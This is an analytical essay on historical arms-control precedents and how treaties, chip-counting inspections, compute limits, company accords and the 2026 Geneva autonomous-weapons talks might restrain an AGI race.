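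The Baruch Plan failed over which country would give up its advantage first. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work, with swift punishment for violators and no veto. His plan built on an earlier American report that, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end and could keep making them until then. Henry Wallace, a member of the American cabinet, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan required it to reveal both at once.

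The Soviet Union proposed the reverse, that every country destroy its atomic bombs within three months, so the Americans would disarm first. In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended any hope of agreement. *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, an essay on the LessWrong website, recounts how the argument continued until the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. The commission closed in 1952, and a much weaker agency followed in 1957. The number of nuclear weapons worldwide rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

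Historians disagree about how seriously to take the negotiations. The US House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* treats the plan as a serious attempt. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. They also doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to Stalin to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

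The plan is a poor test of the case for early limits, because the Americans already had the bomb. A better test would have been the physicist Niels Bohr's proposal in 1944, when he urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic project and start talks before any bomb existed. Roosevelt ignored the advice and wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. Bohr's idea might well have failed too. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, and he distrusted foreign inspectors as much in 1944 as in 1946. But the two sides would at least have been bargaining before either had a bomb to give up.

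The space and seabed treaties succeeded mainly because neither superpower gave up much. A bomb in orbit is harder to aim and control than a missile in a silo, and a launcher fixed to the seabed can't move away from an attacker as a submarine can. Only a few countries could have built either. Still, the space treaty has been useful, and it has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites this as evidence that rules set early can outlive the conditions that produced them. The treaty may not last much longer. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied.

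The laser protocol comes closest of the five to a ban agreed just in time. When governments agreed to the protocol, a Chinese company was already offering a portable blinding laser for sale. The protocol still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so armies kept most of the military benefit. The draft treaty on superintelligence cites the protocol as a precedent for banning a weapon before anyone uses it widely. The comparison is weak, because no government thought blinding lasers would decide a war.

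These cases suggest that governments agree to early limits most easily on weapons they don't much want. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partial exception. The United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against nuclear missiles before either could build an effective one. A working defence would have been extremely valuable, but each side feared that the other would get one first. Only two countries had to agree, and each could use satellites to check for the other's large radars and launch sites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

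The missile defence treaty is probably the best precedent for limits on AI, because it covered a valuable and dangerous technology that was still unfinished. But an AI model has no equivalent of a large radar, so the precedent is stronger for weapons that AI might help to build, such as interceptors, than for AI itself.

How much the other cases apply depends on whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, limits would require the leading country to give up relatively little, as they did in space. If Aschenbrenner is right that the advantage would be decisive, the leader would have a strong reason to refuse limits, as the United States did in 1946. So a government is most likely to accept limits if it doubts that AGI would be decisive, which is the claim that makes limits seem urgent.

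### What forecasts do to the argument

For years, people could use the belief that AGI was decades away to argue for either waiting or starting early. In 2017, JASON's scientists saw it as a reason to hold off spending on AGI, and a diplomat could have made the same argument about treaties. Gubrud instead wanted governments to use the time to agree limits.

Gubrud had the better argument for treaties that take a long time to negotiate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that earlier comprehensive arms agreements took decades to reach. If a weapon is thirty years away and the treaty takes twenty, talks must start within ten years to finish before the weapon arrives. Scharre and Lamberth list seventeen years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading powers met to discuss arms control, often with modest results.

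The one real advantage of waiting was that negotiators would know more about the technology. The 1899 delegates wrote rules for gas shells and balloons but failed to foresee gas canisters and bombers. When a technology is decades away, governments might do better to build contacts and habits of openness than to write detailed bans.

Forecasts of how long a lead will last matter as much as forecasts of when the technology will arrive. In September 1944, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within about four years. Most officials expected a much longer monopoly, and one American war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956. The Soviet test in August 1949 surprised them. Officials who expected to stay ahead for a decade had little reason to offer the Soviet Union an attractive deal. An American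 official who expects a long lead in AI today would have equally little reason to offer China one, though American models have led Chinese models by an average of about seven months.

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon make it much harder to argue that negotiations would be premature, but they also imply that less time remains to negotiate. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in 2025, assumed that AGI was five to ten years away and called this a narrow but usable period. If the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts are right, much of that period has gone.

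The Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967, a little over three years after the 1963 UN resolution that prepared the way for it. If governments began talks on AI weapons in January 2027 and moved equally fast, they would sign a treaty in early 2030. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027, the software weapon in the earlier example would have been ready for more than a year by then, but the missile would still be in development. The treaty could still come before most new hardware, but it would be too late for cyberweapons. Limits on those would have to begin with something faster, such as a joint statement or an informal understanding. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether states keep it.

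Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon also change what each side wants. A leader that expects to win next year has less reason to share, while its rival becomes more desperate for a deal. The forecasts could also be wrong, and if AGI took until 2040, strict limits signed in 2027 would have held back useful AI for over a decade, much as Jeremiah feared. Governments could reduce that harm by agreeing to review the limits when AI reaches certain abilities instead of on a fixed date. A five-year ban like the one on balloons, signed in early 2030, would expire in early 2035, when armies might just be starting to buy the new missile in quantity.

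## What could be limited and how it could be checked

Governments that wanted to restrain a race could limit autonomous weapons, the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions, the training of the most capable AI models, or the mass production of arms. Only a limit on training would restrict AGI itself. Inspectors could check some of these limits much more thoroughly than others.

| Limit on | What inspectors could see | What might expose a cheat | What the limit restricts |
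|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The weapon, but not how its software picks targets | Records of attacks, captured weapons | A weapon that exists now |
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | Almost nothing | Spies and defectors | One use of AI, now and later |
| Training of the most capable models | Chips, data centres, electricity use | Missing chips, unexplained computing | AGI itself |
| Mass production of arms | Factories, materials, finished weapons | Satellite images, counts at factory gates | What AGI could build |

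### Autonomous weapons

Two drones can have identical hardware even though one waits for a person to approve each attack and the other doesn't. The difference is in the software, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, expect AI to make this verification problem worse. An army might retrain a network of farm drones for war in hours, and an uncrewed cargo ship could carry missile launchers and still look like any other cargo ship.

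Records of attacks would give inspectors more evidence. In 2013 Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies store the sensor images and the operator's commands for every attack by a remotely controlled weapon. A computer would turn each record into a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the record, and the army would send only the code to an international organisation. If an attack later looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for its full record and compare it with the code, while the army kept its other records secret.

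This would stop an army from claiming afterwards that a human operator was involved when none was, but the army could still use a tired operator who approves all the machine's suggestions. In a war, the enemy could also examine the software of captured drones, though an army that was careful to hide its cheating would program them to erase it.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In March 2026 the Dutch chairman of the talks said progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, Reuters, 2026). His group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript.

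That report defined lethal autonomous weapons and affirmed the need for meaningful human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. Campaigners complained that it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people directly, and that the United States, Russia and their allies had spent the week weakening it.

The member states met in November to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries in favour. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states in support (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), although Jurist describes them as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

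*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text was weakened over a week of talks. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Friday night, the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and an hour and a half later the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

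The expert group now has a mandate to draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

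The Red Cross has the better case. Under their previous mandate, the experts also had to work out elements of an instrument without deciding its legal status, so the main gain is that they will now draft the instrument itself. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

Even the strongest proposal in Geneva would have done little to limit AGI. It would have covered an AGI that selected and attacked targets by itself, but would have allowed one to design missiles, run factories and plan campaigns as long as a person approved each attack. The 2028 deadline is also later than the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

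### Nuclear launch decisions

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brundage, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, counts this among the early steps towards keeping the use of force under human judgement. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. Russia joined neither statement, and neither provides for inspection.

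It is hard to imagine how anyone could verify such a promise, because inspectors would need access to each country's most closely guarded computers, and what they learned could help an attacker disable those computers. But this promise needs less checking than most, because a state gains little by breaking it. Brundage points out that the United States and China would each generally prefer the other to have secure control of its nuclear weapons.

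The state most likely to break the promise is one that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can give an order. Such a state would have a reason to announce an automatic system, since a secret one deters nobody. But the Soviet Union built Dead Hand partly because it feared such an attack, and still kept it secret.

The promise also covers only the final decision. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If an AI system had combined all the evidence and reported an attack with 99 percent confidence, a person would still have made the decision, but with less to base it on. The promise does not stop a state from using AGI to find a rival's submarines and launchers, which is the greater threat to deterrence.

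### Counting chips and computing

A model's purpose is easier to hide than the machines that train it. Brundage bases much of his hope for inspection on this difference. American companies such as Nvidia, working with manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea and with the Dutch toolmaker ASML, produce most of the world's advanced AI chips. Building another such supply chain is extremely expensive and hard to conceal.

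Inspectors would first count the chips. Manufacturers know how many they have made, so an international agency could record each chip's serial number and each sale, then visit data centres to check that the chips are there. Owners would then have to report how they had used their chips over the year. Because a chip can do only so many calculations a second, inspectors could work out the most that an owner's chips could have done, then subtract every use they could confirm. Brundage calls the remainder "dark compute", and the aim is to keep it too small for a forbidden training run.

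Inspectors need evidence from the chips themselves to confirm what the chips were used for. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The owner would keep records of the training, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of it to see whether they got the same copy. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If someone used 1 percent of a country's declared chips for a forbidden run, checking 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those chips.

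That method works only on chips the inspectors know about. How much harm the others could do depends on where a treaty sets the limit. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, proposed a strict limit in their draft treaty on superintelligence. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the number thought to have been used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a model from 2022, at a declared and monitored site.

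The table gives rough times for hidden H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Newer chips would be several times faster.

| Hidden chips | Electricity needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Time to reach 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 10 months |
| 50,000 | 70 megawatts | 14 hours | 2 months |

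Sixteen hidden chips would be nearly harmless, which is presumably why the draft exempts groups of that size. A thousand would fit in an ordinary warehouse and use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. Satellites would probably miss them, yet someone could use them to exceed the limit in a month. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be far easier to enforce, because anyone trying to exceed it quickly would need tens of thousands of chips and as much power as a town. But it would permit models trained with about five times as much computing as GPT-4.

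A fixed limit also becomes looser every year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train an equally good language model fell by about two thirds each year. At that rate, in less than three years developers could stay within the limit and still match a model that had used 20 times the permitted amount. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into better methods too. Inspectors can't count ideas, so they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to check that restriction.

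Brundage names other gaps. A company can rent chips in another country, and some Chinese firms have reportedly flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to train models there. If China develops a separate supply chain, inspectors will need access to its factories as well. Companies have already bought millions of chips that no international agency recorded. Those chips will matter less as they wear out, but for the first few years nobody could be sure how many there were.

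In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, want governments to build the inspection system before they agree on when to use it. They call it an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment that would let countries jointly halt the most advanced AI work. They think a halt will be necessary and might have to last for decades, but a government that doubts this could still want the ability to stop. Barnett and Scher say the plan's drawbacks include being hard to implement, and that it isn't a complete strategy because it doesn't explain how people would eventually build superintelligence safely.

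### Whether inspectors would learn too much

Vaynman and Volpe's objection about secrets applies here too, because they think inspectors would have to see a model's algorithms and training data. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, whereas Brundage wants a system modelled partly on it.

They disagree less than this suggests, because they have different rules in mind. Inspectors enforcing a limit on the size of training runs only have to measure how much computing each run uses, since a run that is too large breaks the rule whether it is for a hospital or an air force. A ban on military AI would require them to know what the model is for, and Brundage accepts that they probably can't tell this from outward signs. He is hopeful about checking the largest systems but considers it infeasible to check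 the many smaller ones. So counting chips could support a limit on AGI, but not a promise to keep today's AI out of weapons.

Some secrets would still leak. For example, a list of every large data centre would also give saboteurs a list of targets. Brundage hopes that special hardware could confirm facts about a model without revealing the model itself, for example that its owner has not changed certain properties since the last inspection. Both countries would have to trust the hardware, which will be difficult. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions, which the company denied, that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely.

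Brundage proposes such a remote shutdown as one penalty for countries that break the rules or leave the inspection system. He also suggests cutting off supplies of new chips, tariffs, embargoes and, in extreme cases, military action by the countries that have complied. He wants the members to agree in advance which violations would bring which penalty, so that enforcement is not mistaken for a preventive attack. He would also reward compliance, for instance with early access to new commercial AI. The penalties would work best against small countries that depend on imported chips. The United States could hardly switch off China's data centres without provoking the crisis that the agreement was meant to prevent.

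### A cartel of leading states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel that would set rules to keep AI-enabled weapons recognisable. These rules might require military AI to carry a hidden digital mark, run on its own type of chip, stay on separate networks, or reach its decisions in a way people can follow. Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules.

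Rockets provide a precedent for telling military and civilian uses of a similar technology apart. In the early 1960s the superpowers used similar rockets for nuclear missiles and space launches. Armed forces then moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground because these could carry more. Anyone looking at satellite photographs could then distinguish the two, although armed forces hadn't moved the missiles for that purpose.

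For AI, by contrast, armed forces would have to give up some convenience to be recognisable, because separate chips and designs would slow the 30-day adoption of commercial models that Hegseth wants.

Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join the system for commercial reasons. Governments are big customers and can refuse to buy from firms outside it. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also do some of the checking, as customs officers do in the scheme that keeps diamonds mined in war zones out of ordinary trade.

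The obvious way to cheat would be to leave out the mark. An inspector who found an unmarked model would not know whether it was civilian or an illegal weapon. Vaynman and Volpe answer that hiding a weapon becomes harder once openness is normal. They cite Iran, which had already accepted nuclear inspections when it began to pursue weapons, and so found its work harder to conceal. This is a fair point about states that join early, though inspections did not stop Iran from pursuing weapons.

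The cartel's proponents acknowledge that it would fail if a state could keep a secret advantage for long, if cheating brought a large advantage quickly, or if the first state to reach AGI gained an overwhelming ability to attack first. The proposal is therefore designed for a world in which AGI does not bring a decisive advantage. It could make the automated weapons of the next few years less confusing to rivals, but it would not restrain a government that thought it was about to gain such an advantage.

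### Mass production of arms

Gubrud proposed limiting the quantity of weapons. Mass-producing weapons is the most visible thing a state could do with AGI, and a limit would restrict this without stopping anyone from building AGI. Factories need land, power, metal and roads, and satellites can photograph all of these. Inspectors can also count what comes out of the gate, as American inspectors began doing outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk in 1988.

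How often they need to visit depends on how fast production can grow:

growth between visits = 2^(time between visits ÷ doubling time)

Inspectors who visit a factory every three months can miss an increase in output of at most 19 percent if output can double every year. If it can double every month, output could grow to eight times its earlier level between visits, so inspectors would have to be stationed at the factory.

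Missiles and tanks suit this method better than drones. Small workshops can assemble drones, and a factory that makes them for farmers can switch to making them for soldiers. Inspectors might do better to track explosives, which armed drones need and farm drones don't. A million drones with 1.5 kilograms of explosive each would require 1,500 tonnes from the few plants that make military explosives. Mining uses far more explosive than that every year, and a country could try to divert some of it, but most mining explosives are poorly suited to small warheads.

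Since other civilian factories could also switch to making weapons, a treaty might limit stocks of warheads and explosives instead of factories. A state that decided to cheat would then at least need longer to build a usable arsenal. Of the four options, this one would do the most to slow a sudden build-up, but governments have paid it the least attention, and there are no known talks on it.

### The White House accord

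The American government has so far preferred company promises to treaties. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI) signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

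In December Reuters reported the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and minimum standards for their controls are due by the end of January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

The accord limits neither AGI nor any weapon. A company could pass every audit and still train the most powerful model it can afford, then sell it to the Pentagon. No Chinese company signed, and no foreign government sees the audit results. The accord might be useful later, because auditors who learn to check one company's records could help design the inspections a treaty would need.

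The US government also tests some models itself. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let officials examine new models for national security risks before their release. If a company kept its best model for its own use, officials might never examine it. Chinese officials could easily see the same arrangement as a way for the US government to find military uses early.

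### Restraint by single companies

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, after Anthropic would not give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

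OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the president's order. It said the contract contained similar protections, though the contract allowed all lawful uses. The Pentagon could turn to another supplier, so one company's refusal did little to limit what it could do. Anthropic would also have had trouble checking that a customer kept to its rules. Amodei said he did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike.

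Anthropic's rule on fully autonomous weapons was about present-day systems and might not be permanent. Amodei had argued that current AI was too unreliable to control these weapons, but accepted that they might one day be important for national defence.

The company's later decision concerned AGI more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue during the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

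The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the six weeks. This is a forecasters' judgement, but such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and its competitors have not stopped. If every leading company, including the Chinese ones, paused training and experiments for the same six weeks, dangerous abilities would be postponed by much closer to six weeks. Each company would then want to know that the others' chips were idle.
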